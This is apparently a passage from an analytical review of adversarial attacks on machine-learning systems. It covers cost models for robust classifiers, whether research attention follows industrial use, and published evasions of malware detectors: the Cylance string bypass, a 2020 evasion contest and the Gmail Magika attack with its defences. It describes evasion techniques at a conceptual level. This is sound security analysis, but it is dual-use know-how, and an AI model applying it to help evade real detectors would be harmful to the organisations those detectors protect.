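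Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the fraction of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. Leaving training costs aside, the two models break even when

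$$c_a \, p \,(A - z) = c_n \,(1-p)\, z$$

The left side is what robustness saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses through additional errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Most robust models lose more accuracy than that, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one.

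The result depends heavily on assuming that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the robust model can give up 8.7 percentage points and still break even. At a hundred times the harm, it can give up almost 48. But if only one input in 10,000 is an attack, it can give up only 0.94 points, even at a hundred times the harm. Both assumptions about success rates favour the robust model, so the real margins are narrower. Still, a bank whose fraud detector misses a deliberate theft may well be in the hundredfold range. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, because a thief can move the money to a country that will not return it.

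Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot that applies the same kind of reasoning to an actual defence. An organisation would prefer that defence to an undefended model only if it believed that attackers using one specified method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The other half of the argument is that attackers often have easier options. For someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis, editing the medical record is easier than altering the scan so that the model misreads it. A malware author can buy or download a packer, a tool that disguises a program's contents, instead of computing an adversarial example. Attackers who know enough for a white-box attack have usually broken into the company already, so a robust model would be a second line of defence at best.

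Defenders can also make attacks harder. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or a cryptographic key before the system answers, retraining the model often enough that an attack stops working, and having people check a random sample of predictions. These checks also help the organisation estimate how large p could be.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) give similar advice in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* after examining deployed systems with millions of users. They had full access to the software and the models, yet found that an attacker seldom succeeds at the first attempt. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs would therefore make an attack much harder. Apruzzese and colleagues describe layered defences at Facebook, where a spammer must get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before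 a model evaluates the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check was responsible.

On this view, fooling the model seldom determines whether the attacker gets what they want, so most organisations should first secure the system around the model.

However, adding parts to a system does not always make it safer. Evtimov and colleagues traced many of the vulnerabilities they found to the code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it received data they were not designed to handle. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise warn that complexity does not imply robustness.

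The argument about simpler attacks is a good reason not to spend the security budget on robust models first, but it doesn't make the detector trustworthy. If packing gets malware past a detector, the buyer has an infected network even if the attacker never computed a gradient. Evtimov and colleagues say that unsophisticated attacks are more probable and "just as hard to defend against".

The formula's result also depends on whose costs go into it. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays the ransom, while the detector's maker loses very little because its contract or insurance covers the fault. A vendor could therefore correctly calculate that robustness is not worth the money to the vendor, even when it is worth the money to a hospital that buys the product.

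Raff and colleagues are closer to Adversa on critical products than their paper's title suggests. They rate evasion by attackers with partial or no knowledge of the model as "realistic", though this is their own judgement. They recommend robust models as part of the defence for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also concede that there were few other ways to defend one antivirus product, which anyone could buy and take apart. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest way into a system if companies keep closing the others.

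### Signatures and human checkers also fail

None of this shows a buyer what to use instead, because the alternatives to machine learning can be fooled too. Before machine learning, antivirus products relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. Malware authors evaded them with programs that encrypt their contents and vary the decryption code, so that each copy looks different. A good disguise can fool a guard who compares faces with photographs. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about hand-written rules and people in general, and add that even small changes of the kind used against image classifiers can mislead people who have little time to look.

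An evasion shows that a detector sometimes fails at its main function, but signatures fail at it too, so the argument from purpose to trust needs a comparison. To justify removing the AI, a critic would have to show that the product does worse with it than without it. Gilmer and colleagues show only that this comparison is necessary, because they give no failure rates for signatures or guards.

Many products use the model alongside older methods. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical malware detectors assuming that a determined attacker can fool them. The detector may be there to catch known families of malware from unskilled attackers, or to send suspicious files to the right analyst. Used this way, a fallible detector can still improve the product. At a checkpoint with both a camera and a guard, an impostor has to fool both, and would probably choose a realistic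 mask over patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

Machine learning could still be worse than what it replaces. Gilmer and colleagues note that its failures may not resemble those of people or ordinary software, and that tests on ordinary data may not reveal them. Failures can also spread further, because an input that fools one copy of a model will normally fool every identical copy, whereas a guard who admits an impostor at one door does not weaken the guard at the next. Signatures share that weakness, but a vendor can add a signature for a file it missed, while Evtimov and colleagues found that security flaws are considerably harder to patch when they are in a model.

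### What evidence could decide

The three positions differ on matters of fact that researchers can investigate:

- **Do researchers attack the applications that industry uses most?** If they do, Adversa is right about what drives scrutiny. If image classification leads mainly because its datasets are public, the counts are a poor guide to exposure.
- **Do published attacks defeat malware detectors and face recognition products in service?** Adversa's case for distrust needs attacks that outsiders can carry out at a tolerable cost in time, expertise and failed attempts. Success against a model that the researchers trained themselves is not enough.
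- **When an attack fools the model, how often does the rest of the system prevent the harm?** Raff and colleagues need the answer to be "usually", including in hospitals and cars, where a failure can injure someone.
- **Do real attackers use these methods, or do they keep to cheaper ones?** The answer would put a number on p, which Raff and colleagues had to estimate.
- **Under the same attacks, do products with AI fail more often than signatures or human checkers?** If they fail less often, the attacks are a reason to improve the AI and not to remove it.
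- **When researchers test an application that few have studied, do they find it easier to attack than image classification?** Adversa's warning about neglected applications predicts that they will.

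## Whether research attention follows industrial use

To show that researchers attack the most widely used applications, one has to measure use separately from research. Adversa's staff sorted papers by application, dataset and industry, but they did not count products, users or sales. Adversa nevertheless describes several applications as popular, calling face and speech recognition "a natural part of our daily lives" and writing that medical imaging and malware detection "have disrupted their industries".

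These descriptions are plausible, but they can't support a ranking. Medical imaging and malware detection get the same description, though malware detection has more than twice as many attack cases. For image classification, which has far more cases than any other application, Adversa names no product and says only that the application spans industries.

Adversa's own history of the field also fits its claim poorly. Adversa describes research before 2019 as exploratory and "mostly on toy models and datasets", and nearly half of the papers in its collection date from those years. The rest are from 2019, for which Adversa reports hundreds of attacks on real-world applications.

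### Adversa's ranking of industries

Adversa assigned the most cases to the internet, cybersecurity and biometrics industries. It says these industries adopted AI early and have mature systems and large stores of data that attract attackers. But it gives no date or rate of adoption for any industry. If it inferred early adoption from the attacks themselves, its explanation is circular.

Adversa never argues this explicitly, and its staff probably relied on their general knowledge of these industries, so its claim is better described as untested than as circular. But a reader who used the ranking to judge where companies use AI most would be reasoning in a circle.

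Finance doesn't fit Adversa's explanation well, since it accounts for only 4% of the research. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) names finance, healthcare and cybersecurity as high-stakes industries that widely use tabular data (records arranged in rows and columns). Banks use models trained on such data to detect fraud and score credit applicants. Given this wide use, 4% looks low, although wide use in 2025 doesn't prove early adoption.

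Adversa's industry table has a second column, "transferable risk", which also counts attacks on similar models in other industries. Its values run from 41% to 97%, whereas the research shares run from 1% to 23%. Adversa does not define the percentages. If they are shares of all attack cases, then even for an industry with the highest research share (23%) and the lowest transferable risk (41%), 18 of the 41 points would come from attacks in other industries. At least 44% of every value would therefore depend on the judgement of Adversa's experts. The column can't measure industrial use either, because it builds on the same research counts.

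Biometric Update's *Research into making AI safe soars*, a trade-press article about the report, makes the related criticism that large parts of the report rest on the opinions of the company's own team, and calls for more hard statistics.

### Measures of use

Medical imaging has the best independent measure, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed all 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, which came from 576 manufacturers:

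| Period | Devices authorised | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 135 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 264 |

The FDA authorised 331 AI medical devices in 2025, the most in the agency's history, according to MedTech Dive. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports that the FDA's list had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology.

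The list is only a rough guide to actual use. The FDA warns that it is not comprehensive, because staff identify devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the authorisation summaries. Some products appear more than once, because each separately authorised version gets its own entry. The radiology entries include software that plans radiation treatment as well as software that reads scans. Most importantly, Lee and Youn caution that "authorization is not adoption", because a company can get permission to sell a device that few hospitals ever buy.

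For the other three applications, the works compared here contain no count of products or users:

| Application | Place and share in Adversa's count | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 2nd, 6.7% | Adversa's description only |
| Malware detection | 4th, 4.3% | Adversa's description only |
| Medical imaging | 10th, 1.9% | 232 authorised AI devices of all medical kinds by the end of 2019, 1,430 by the end of 2025 |
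| Credit or fraud scoring | Outside the top ten | Described by Dyrmishi and colleagues as widespread, without figures |

Credit scoring makes up at most 1.9% of the cases when counted as a separate application, but Adversa may have classified some attacks on credit scoring under data analytics, which makes up 6.4%.

Figures for the missing rows would probably come in different units, such as users or cameras for face recognition, installations for antivirus software, and decisions for a lender's model. One credit model may score millions of applicants, while an authorised scan reader may not be used at all, so 1,430 devices cannot be ranked above or below a given number of cameras. Comparing ranks avoids this problem only if someone first decides which measure of use matters. Even then, four applications are too few for a convincing test. They can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings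 would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly.

Adversa's count ends in 2019, and the FDA authorised 84% of the 1,430 medical devices after that. Researchers were therefore attacking models that read medical images before most of these devices reached the market. This is weak evidence against Adversa's claim, because the 232 earlier devices were enough to attract some attention. A better test would check whether attacks on medical imaging increased sixfold, as the number of devices did, but none of the counts described so far tracks that application year by year.

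Lee and Youn give the usual explanations for why radiology dominates the list, including that scans were digitised early, large labelled datasets are available and image classification is a well-defined task. All three would attract attack researchers as well as manufacturers. Industrial use and attack research could therefore rise together without either causing the other, so even a strong correlation would not show that researchers follow industry.

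### Benchmark datasets

The best evidence that convenience guides research attention comes from the datasets researchers choose. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that steal a model by training a copy on its outputs. These attacks are a useful test of whether attention follows industrial use, because they make commercial sense only against a model offered as a service.

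Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour, of which 47 targeted image classifiers. That is 48%, close to the 43.4% that Adversa found for attacks of all kinds. They then recorded which datasets the researchers had used to train the target models in the 47 papers:

| Dataset | What its pictures show | Papers, out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, in ten categories | 38 |
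| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Items of clothing | 18 |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | 15 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects, in 100 categories | 8 |

Many papers used several datasets, so the counts add up to more than 47. All but two of the papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Of the six datasets, only the traffic-sign dataset corresponds directly to a safety-critical function, and 13 of the 47 papers used it.

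Researchers have a good reason to keep using the same few datasets. To claim that a new attack improves on an old one, they have to run both under the same conditions, and the old one was probably tested on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues call it crucial to use the same target datasets as the earlier attacks in a comparison. Each paper that does so gives the next researcher another reason to choose the same dataset, regardless of what companies are using.

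Commercial services are also hard to study. Oliynyk and colleagues note that copying a company's model may destroy its intellectual property, even if the purpose is scientific. The company can change the model during the experiment, and outsiders often can't measure how accurate their copy is on the original task. Oliynyk and colleagues still recommend testing attacks on real services, as a few researchers have done.

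The narrow choice of datasets affects the results. Attacks generally work better on classifiers of handwritten digits than on those trained on more complex images. One attack that sends random noise as its queries works on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10. None of the 47 papers targeted the more advanced model types that ranked highest on CIFAR-10.

Researchers also tend to assume much freer access than companies allow. Most of the experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and attacks that start without any real pictures often need millions. In a survey of practitioners that Oliynyk and colleagues cite, the most common answer was that outsiders could not query the model at all. Some companies that set a limit allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or even fewer than 100. However, the second most common answer was that there was no limit, so some services would be open to these attacks.

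Model theft makes up only 1.9% of the attack cases in Adversa's count, and researchers' habits may differ in other parts of the field. Still, this is more direct evidence that researchers choose targets for convenience than Adversa offers that they follow industrial use. These researchers could have chosen any image task, and they nearly always chose one that was public, small and already familiar to their readers.

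### Attacks on tabular models

Models that work on tabular data should attract a lot of research attention if that attention closely follows industrial use. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four academic databases in early 2025 for papers that introduced new evasion attacks on these models. They began with 853 papers and kept 22, then found another 31 by following citations and searching Google Scholar. The 53 papers appeared between 2018 and 2024.

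Fifty-three papers is a small number for models that banks, hospitals and security teams depend on, but the search was narrow. Its main query required the phrase "tabular data", which a paper on fraud detection may never use. Dyrmishi and colleagues also excluded papers that mainly proposed defences or reused known attacks, as well as attacks that change the original object before software converts it into a row of numbers. That last exclusion would rule out most attacks that edit a malware file directly. The 53 papers therefore cannot be compared with Adversa's 1,932 to calculate a share of research.

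Comparisons within the review are safer. Of the 53 papers, 24 proposed general methods, 19 dealt with cybersecurity, 5 with finance and 5 with other fields. Dyrmishi and colleagues find the size of the cybersecurity group unsurprising because the field is inherently adversarial. This suggests that researchers may prefer applications with an obvious attacker, rather than those that are widely used or convenient to study. But fraud detection also has an obvious attacker, and it received much less attention. A complete lack of public data cannot be the reason, since a fraud dataset is among the five used most often in the reviewed papers.

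Tabular models are also harder to attack properly than image classifiers. An attacker can change a pixel to any value on its scale and still have a valid picture. In a loan application, the applicant's date of birth cannot change, and total debt must equal the sum of the separate debts. An attack designed for images ignores these rules and may produce a record that a simple validity check would reject. A small change can also alter the correct decision. If the attacker changes only "employed" to "unemployed", the bank would be right to reject the loan, so the attacker has not fooled the model.

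Of the 53 papers, 44 considered whether the altered records were possible, but only 13 enforced all three kinds of rule in the review: which entries can change, what values they can take and how they depend on one another. The same kind of distance measure that researchers use for pixels appeared in 34 papers, although a small numerical change to a record may be absurd and a large one ordinary. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that researchers kept these measures because they fit existing attack methods and no standard alternative exists.

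Convenience also affected the choice of data. The papers used 61 datasets, 12 of them from before 2010. One rates the quality of wine, and another is a table of iris flower measurements from 1936, a subject on which attackers have no obvious reason to deceive a model. Such data may be adequate for checking that a method works, but it is of little use for judging a bank's exposure. One paper was an exception and measured its attack's success by how much money the bank lost.

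More than half of the 61 datasets appear in only one paper, so researchers who attack tabular models have no common benchmark, whereas image researchers have CIFAR-10. The lack of one makes results harder to compare and may discourage people from entering the field. If so, the convenience of a shared dataset would help explain why there are so many image papers and so few tabular ones.

### Which came first

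The timing of research also helps separate the two explanations. If researchers follow industry, their interest should rise after a technology comes into wide use. Adversa instead traces the field's fast growth to the first attack on neural networks. It adds that academics alone drove the research for a long time, and that corporate laboratories began to invest as companies adopted AI. On this account, a scientific discovery started the growth and industrial use later added to it.

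The number of new attack papers on tabular models rose until 2021 and then levelled off. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that growing interest in generative AI (systems that produce text or pictures) may have drawn researchers away, not that companies stopped adopting tabular models. This is plausible for the later years, but the mass release of chatbots cannot have ended the growth, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost a year after the peak. Dyrmishi and colleagues dated papers by their first appearance as preprints where they could, so slow publication is unlikely to explain the gap. Vision papers also peaked in 2021 in the dataset of Shapira and colleagues. The cause may instead have been earlier research on large models or a shortage of new ideas.

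Researchers were attacking language systems before ChatGPT. Such attacks made up 13% of the attacks in Adversa's count, which ended almost three years before ChatGPT's release. This figure includes attacks on speech recognition and machine translation, which had many users at the time, so it is compatible with the idea that researchers follow popular products.

In 2021 Adversa also wrote that language was less explored than vision and would become an attractive target as the technology matured. The rise in AI safety papers that Silva counted fits that forecast, but the count covers all kinds of safety research, so it doesn't show when the growth in attacks began. Determining whether it began before or after November 2022 would require a yearly count of attacks on language models that spans that date and uses the same search rules throughout.

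The targets of model theft research have changed along with the technology. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, researchers who steal text models started with simple text classifiers, moved on to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and later tried large language models. In one study, researchers trained open models to imitate ChatGPT. The copies learned its style but were much less accurate about facts. The researchers could only do this after ChatGPT was released, and they presumably chose it partly because it was famous.

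Even a sharp rise in attack research on language models after ChatGPT's release would not show that researchers follow industrial use, because the release made these models both more popular and easier to attack. Anyone could now type a request into a web page and see whether the model refused it, without collecting data or training anything. To separate the two effects, someone could compare a closed model that has millions of users with a freely downloadable one that hardly anyone uses. Researchers should attack the closed model more often if they mainly follow use, and the downloadable one more often if convenience matters more.

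## Malware detection: whether published attacks defeat products in service

A complete attack is harder to carry out on a malware detector than on an image classifier, which probably helps explain why malware detectors have a tenth as many attack cases. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, consider security more relevant to this research than image recognition because it has real adversaries with clear aims. A ransomware author, for example, earns nothing from a program that an antivirus product blocks. They attribute the focus on images partly to the popularity of image recognition and partly to the difficulty of a complete attack on security software.

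### How a learned detector scores a file

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that BlackBerry sold in 2019, is a typical example. A parser first extracts the file's features, which can be anything about the file that software can measure (BlackBerry, 2019). Common features are the text strings in the file and the operating-system functions it calls. A model then combines the features into a score.

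Attacks on images usually change many pixel values slightly in a chosen direction. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that this does not work on programs because a changed byte, unlike a changed pixel, may crash the program or alter what it does. If the attacker replaces a command to write to a file with one to read it, the program may get past the detector but no longer do its harm.

Many features also can't be changed by small amounts. A program either calls a function or doesn't, and there is no obvious way to measure whether writing a file is closer to reading one or to changing a system setting. Some features are also much easier to alter than others. Adding text to the end of a program is simple, but adding function calls takes purpose-built software.

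Large programs can help an attacker. Programs range from a few kilobytes to several gigabytes, and a detector that accepts a fixed amount of input has to cut long files short. If an attacker hides harmful code near the end of a 100-megabyte program, a detector that stops reading before that point receives the same input as it would for the harmless original.

### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a formal account of these difficulties. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping φ, which is the parser's job in an antivirus product, turns a program z into a feature list x:

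$$x = \varphi(z)$$

In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to a program's feature vector x that brings the score of x + δ below the detector's threshold. A problem-space attack requires the attacker to produce a working program that scores below the threshold. Attackers can't simply work back from features to a program, because many programs share the same features and some feature lists match no working program. For images, they can follow the gradient back to the pixels, but a parser for programs usually has no gradient.

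If T is the set of edits the attacker makes to the program, its new features are

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where η stands for the side-effect features, which the attacker adds only to keep the program valid. Suppose a malicious program scores 1.0 and the detector blocks anything at zero or above. Adding a feature with a weight of −1.4 should lower the score to −0.4. But if the code containing that feature needs two supporting components, each with a weight of 0.3, the score ends up at 0.2 and the detector still blocks the program.

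Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that anyone designing a problem-space attack should state:

| Constraint | For an image | For a malicious program |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Pixel values must stay on their scale | The attacker may be able to add code but not safely remove any |
| Preserved semantics | The picture still shows the same thing | The program still does its harm |
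| Plausibility | A person sees a normal picture | An analyst who inspects the file sees a believable program |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives compression | The change survives the removal of unused code |

They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits. The reverse holds if the attacker can make every permitted feature change exactly, with no side effects. Image attackers can nearly do this because they can set each pixel independently, but malware authors cannot.

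A success rate measured only in feature space may overstate what a malware author could do. It may also understate it if the researchers limited how many features could change, because a malware author has no reason to obey that limit. Pierazzi and colleagues counted roughly 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 from the previous six years, and many of the 40 tested attacks only in feature space. Attacks on real files had weaknesses too. For example, an earlier one by Rosenberg and others left traces that simple tools could find without machine learning.

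Pierazzi and colleagues then used real Android apps to attack DREBIN, a linear detector from the research literature, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly across features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a third of them for testing. Before any attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 (90%) of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, while the hardened version caught only 4,108 (69%).

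The researchers knew everything about both detectors. They added code from harmless apps to malicious ones and arranged for it never to run. Whenever their software finished altering an app without crashing, the detector classified that app as harmless. Altering an app took a few minutes on average. The hardened detector required more changes but stopped none of the attacks.

This shows that malicious apps can evade detection and still work, but the result comes from white-box attacks on research detectors. Both detectors examine an app without running it. Because the added code never runs, a product that also monitored the app's behaviour should have recorded the same malicious activity as before.

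### The Cylance bypass of 2019

 

On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber published an attack on CylancePROTECT, which customers were then using. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they downloaded the product and analysed its engine and model. They found that the model relied heavily on text strings and had a strong bias towards a particular game. Adding a selected list of strings to malicious files changed their scores enough to avoid detection. This worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Ashkenazy said the analysis, bypass and write-up took about a week.

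The two men had no help from the vendor and did not warn it before publishing. BlackBerry (2019) first confirmed that the technique could bypass the product's anti-malware component, then added on 21 July that the bypass worked only in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives a reported success rate of about 85% and the vendor's own figure of 50%. It concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

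BlackBerry changed the parser to detect tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to check the fix. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's techniques and some other techniques, and that the updated product detected every variation.

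The test is good evidence that the repair stopped the original attack, but weaker evidence about new ones, partly because BlackBerry does not give the number of files tested. If SE Labs had tested 30, for example, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10% despite a perfect result. The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to be enough for attackers to evade detection, but it based this on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder.

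Skylight measured how often the model misjudged files, not how often the malware went on to infect computers. BlackBerry pointed out that the product also had memory and script defences, and the published figures do not show how often those would have stopped the altered malware.

Skylight also chose its target partly for convenience. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Cylance was well known, relied almost purely on AI and was easy to download, whereas CrowdStrike's product was harder to get. He thought products from Symantec and Trend Micro gave their models too little weight to be at risk. He suspected that two other AI-based products were vulnerable to a similar process, but reported no test of either. The case shows that outsiders used few resources to defeat the main detector of one product in service. It does not show how many other products they could have defeated.

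### The 2020 evasion contest

A contest in 2020 let many attackers try the same detectors. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) lists CUJO AI, VMRay and MRG Effitas as partners. In the first edition, held in 2019, teams altered malware to get past three models. The main addition in 2020 was a round in which teams submitted their own detectors, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*.

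According to Apruzzese and colleagues, each detector had to catch at least 90% of malicious files, raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless ones and return a result within five seconds. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs, which they could change in any way that preserved the harmful function. They could not see inside the detectors, but they could submit files and read the estimated probability that each was malicious.

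*Against All Odds* (Erwin Quiring and others, 2020) describes the winning detector, which combined several different models with a stateful defence that tracked earlier submissions to recognise someone testing variations of the same file. It stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, including this one, using a simple method that needed no gradients. They embedded the malware in another program. The same team also came second in the defence round, according to DeepSec's *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (2020).

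Apruzzese and colleagues call the detectors "competition-grade". They were not products in service, so the attacks did not expose a fault in any vendor's product. The attackers may have faced a harder task than usual in one respect, because the false-alarm rate of 1% is more than most vendors could accept. It would mean 50 false alarms on a computer with 5,000 harmless programs. But the attackers also saw exact probabilities and did not have to get past the rest of a security system, which made their task easier.

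In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that if someone used most published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within hours and force the attacker to rewrite the software that generates the files. Battista Biggio, who led the early PDF experiment, replied that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, and had never aimed to bypass a complete antivirus system. Berlin's claim is plausible for mass attacks, but it is a bet and not a test result, and it is less reassuring for an organisation that faces a single, carefully prepared file.

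### Gmail's file router in 2025

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed test of a production system. It examines how Gmail checks attachments. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission.

Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first compares a file with known signatures, then identifies its type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Gmail identifies types partly with Magika, a neural network that Google had also released to the public. The researchers attacked Magika, hoping that Gmail would send a malicious PDF to a scanner for another file type.

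Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Gmail used the same weights as the public version, so any outsider could have made a white-box attack. In a test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes per file was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of them, but this test ignored whether the files still worked. When the researchers changed only bytes that could be altered without breaking the file, in seven common formats, they needed 13 bytes to reach 90% and more to reach 100%.

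These percentages measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, not how often malware got through Gmail. The researchers report one successful demonstration against the complete system. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, altered it to mislead both Magika and older file-type tools, and removed the ".pdf" ending from its name. Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled.

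Several protections still worked. Gmail immediately blocked files ending in ".exe", and it appeared to send files that kept the ".pdf" ending to the PDF scanner however Magika classified them. The attack kept the file from reaching that scanner but did not defeat the scanner itself. The missing ending could make a recipient less likely to open the file, though the PDF still opened correctly on one version of Linux. Nasr and colleagues do not report what happened to the same renamed PDF without the byte changes, so it is hard to tell how much fooling Magika contributed.

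They then looked for a way to protect Gmail's private copy while leaving a version public. In these tests, the attacker no longer had the target's weights and had to rely on transfer from substitute models:

| Defence | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | Success falls from 90% to 35% with 10 changed bytes and one substitute | With more substitutes, success approaches that of a direct attack |
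| Keep secret which bytes the model reads | Success falls sharply with one substitute | With many substitutes, it rises above 90% |
| Adversarial training | Helps against attacks that change few bytes | Accuracy on ordinary files falls from 99% to 97%, or below 90% in the strongest version |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | Success is 20% with 50 changed bytes | Attackers who have the key or can query the model at length may still succeed |

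The last defence applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before the model reads the bytes. Full encryption would hide the patterns Magika needs, but a single round leaves enough for Magika to identify most files. An attacker without the key can't train a close copy of the model. The researchers tested this defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models. It added less than a microsecond per file. Google deployed it in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues write that none of their attacks still works there.

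The fall from 90% to 20% overstates the effect of the encryption, because the first attacker had the model's exact weights and the second did not. But keeping the weights secret would not have been enough on its own, since attackers with many substitute models overcame the simpler defences. Changing a large number of bytes can still cause errors in the new defence, even if the attacker chooses them at random.

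### Repeated attempts

A high detection rate can give false comfort if an attacker is free to keep trying. Suppose a detector catches each altered version of a malicious program with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n versions gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

For 14 versions this is about 51%, and for 45 it is about 90%.

The attempts are probably not independent, because the versions share most of their code and the same model scores them all. Suppose the detector catches every version of 95% of malicious programs and no version of the other 5%. Its detection rate is still 95%, but an attacker with one program has a 5% chance of success whether they try one version or 45. Feedback, by contrast, makes repeated attempts more effective. Attackers in the 2020 contest could see which changes lowered a file's score, and someone who learns from each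 attempt may need far fewer than 14. Once an attacker has found a general weakness, as Skylight did, most altered files may evade detection on the first attempt.

A second layer of detection helps considerably if it misses different files than the first. If it catches 80% of what the first layer misses, each version gets through with probability 0.01. The attacker then needs 69 versions for an even chance of getting one through and 230 for a 90% chance. If both layers rely on the same features, they will tend to miss the same files, and the second adds little.

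The stateful defence in *Against All Odds* limits how many attempts an attacker can make. In the example with one layer, a service that blocked a sender after five rejected versions would keep the attacker's chance of success to about 23%, unless the attacker could return under another name. This defence suits an email service, because every attempt passes through the provider's computers. It is less useful for an antivirus program that attackers can install and test on their own machines.

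### How far to trust a learned detector

The Cylance case best supports Adversa's argument about trust. Two outsiders defeated a security product's main function in about a week, using resources available to many criminals. A customer could not have learned of this weakness from the product's results on ordinary malware.

Signature matching, the older method, would probably have done better against Skylight's attack. Skylight only added strings to known malware, so the original code remained in the file, and a signature based on part of that code should still have matched. But the contest winners described their samples as XOR-based in their talk, which means they scrambled the program's bytes with a simple operation. This would hide the original code from many signatures as well.

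Elastic, a security vendor, argues in *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* that learned detectors can recognise new malware samples and families that signatures miss. Elastic has a commercial interest in this view, but the weakness of signatures is well established. According to Google figures quoted by Nasr and colleagues, Magika allowed 11% more files to reach specialised scanners for malicious documents. Removing Magika because of the attack would have meant giving up that improvement.

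The evidence therefore gives more reason to distrust a learned detector used alone than to distrust every product that contains one. Skylight's researchers and the CERT Coordination Center both recommended combining machine learning with signatures and other established methods. Skylight acknowledged that the vendor must then maintain several systems and loses the promised advantages of light computing demands and infrequent updates.

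None of these tests measured how often altered malware gets through a complete product and infects a computer. Skylight tested one component, the contest used detectors built for it, and the Gmail study tracked one file only as far as delivery.

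## Face recognition: whether published attacks defeat products in service

Court and police records include cases in which criminals got past a complete face recognition product, evidence that the malware tests lacked. As far as those records show, the criminals used different methods from the researchers. This is partly because of how these systems decide that two pictures show the same person.

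### How a system compares faces

A face recognition system first finds the face in a picture and adjusts it to a standard size and position. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction. A common measure of the agreement between two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

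$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity s equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system declares a match if s reaches a threshold the operator chose. With a higher threshold, the system admits fewer impostors but turns away more genuine users.

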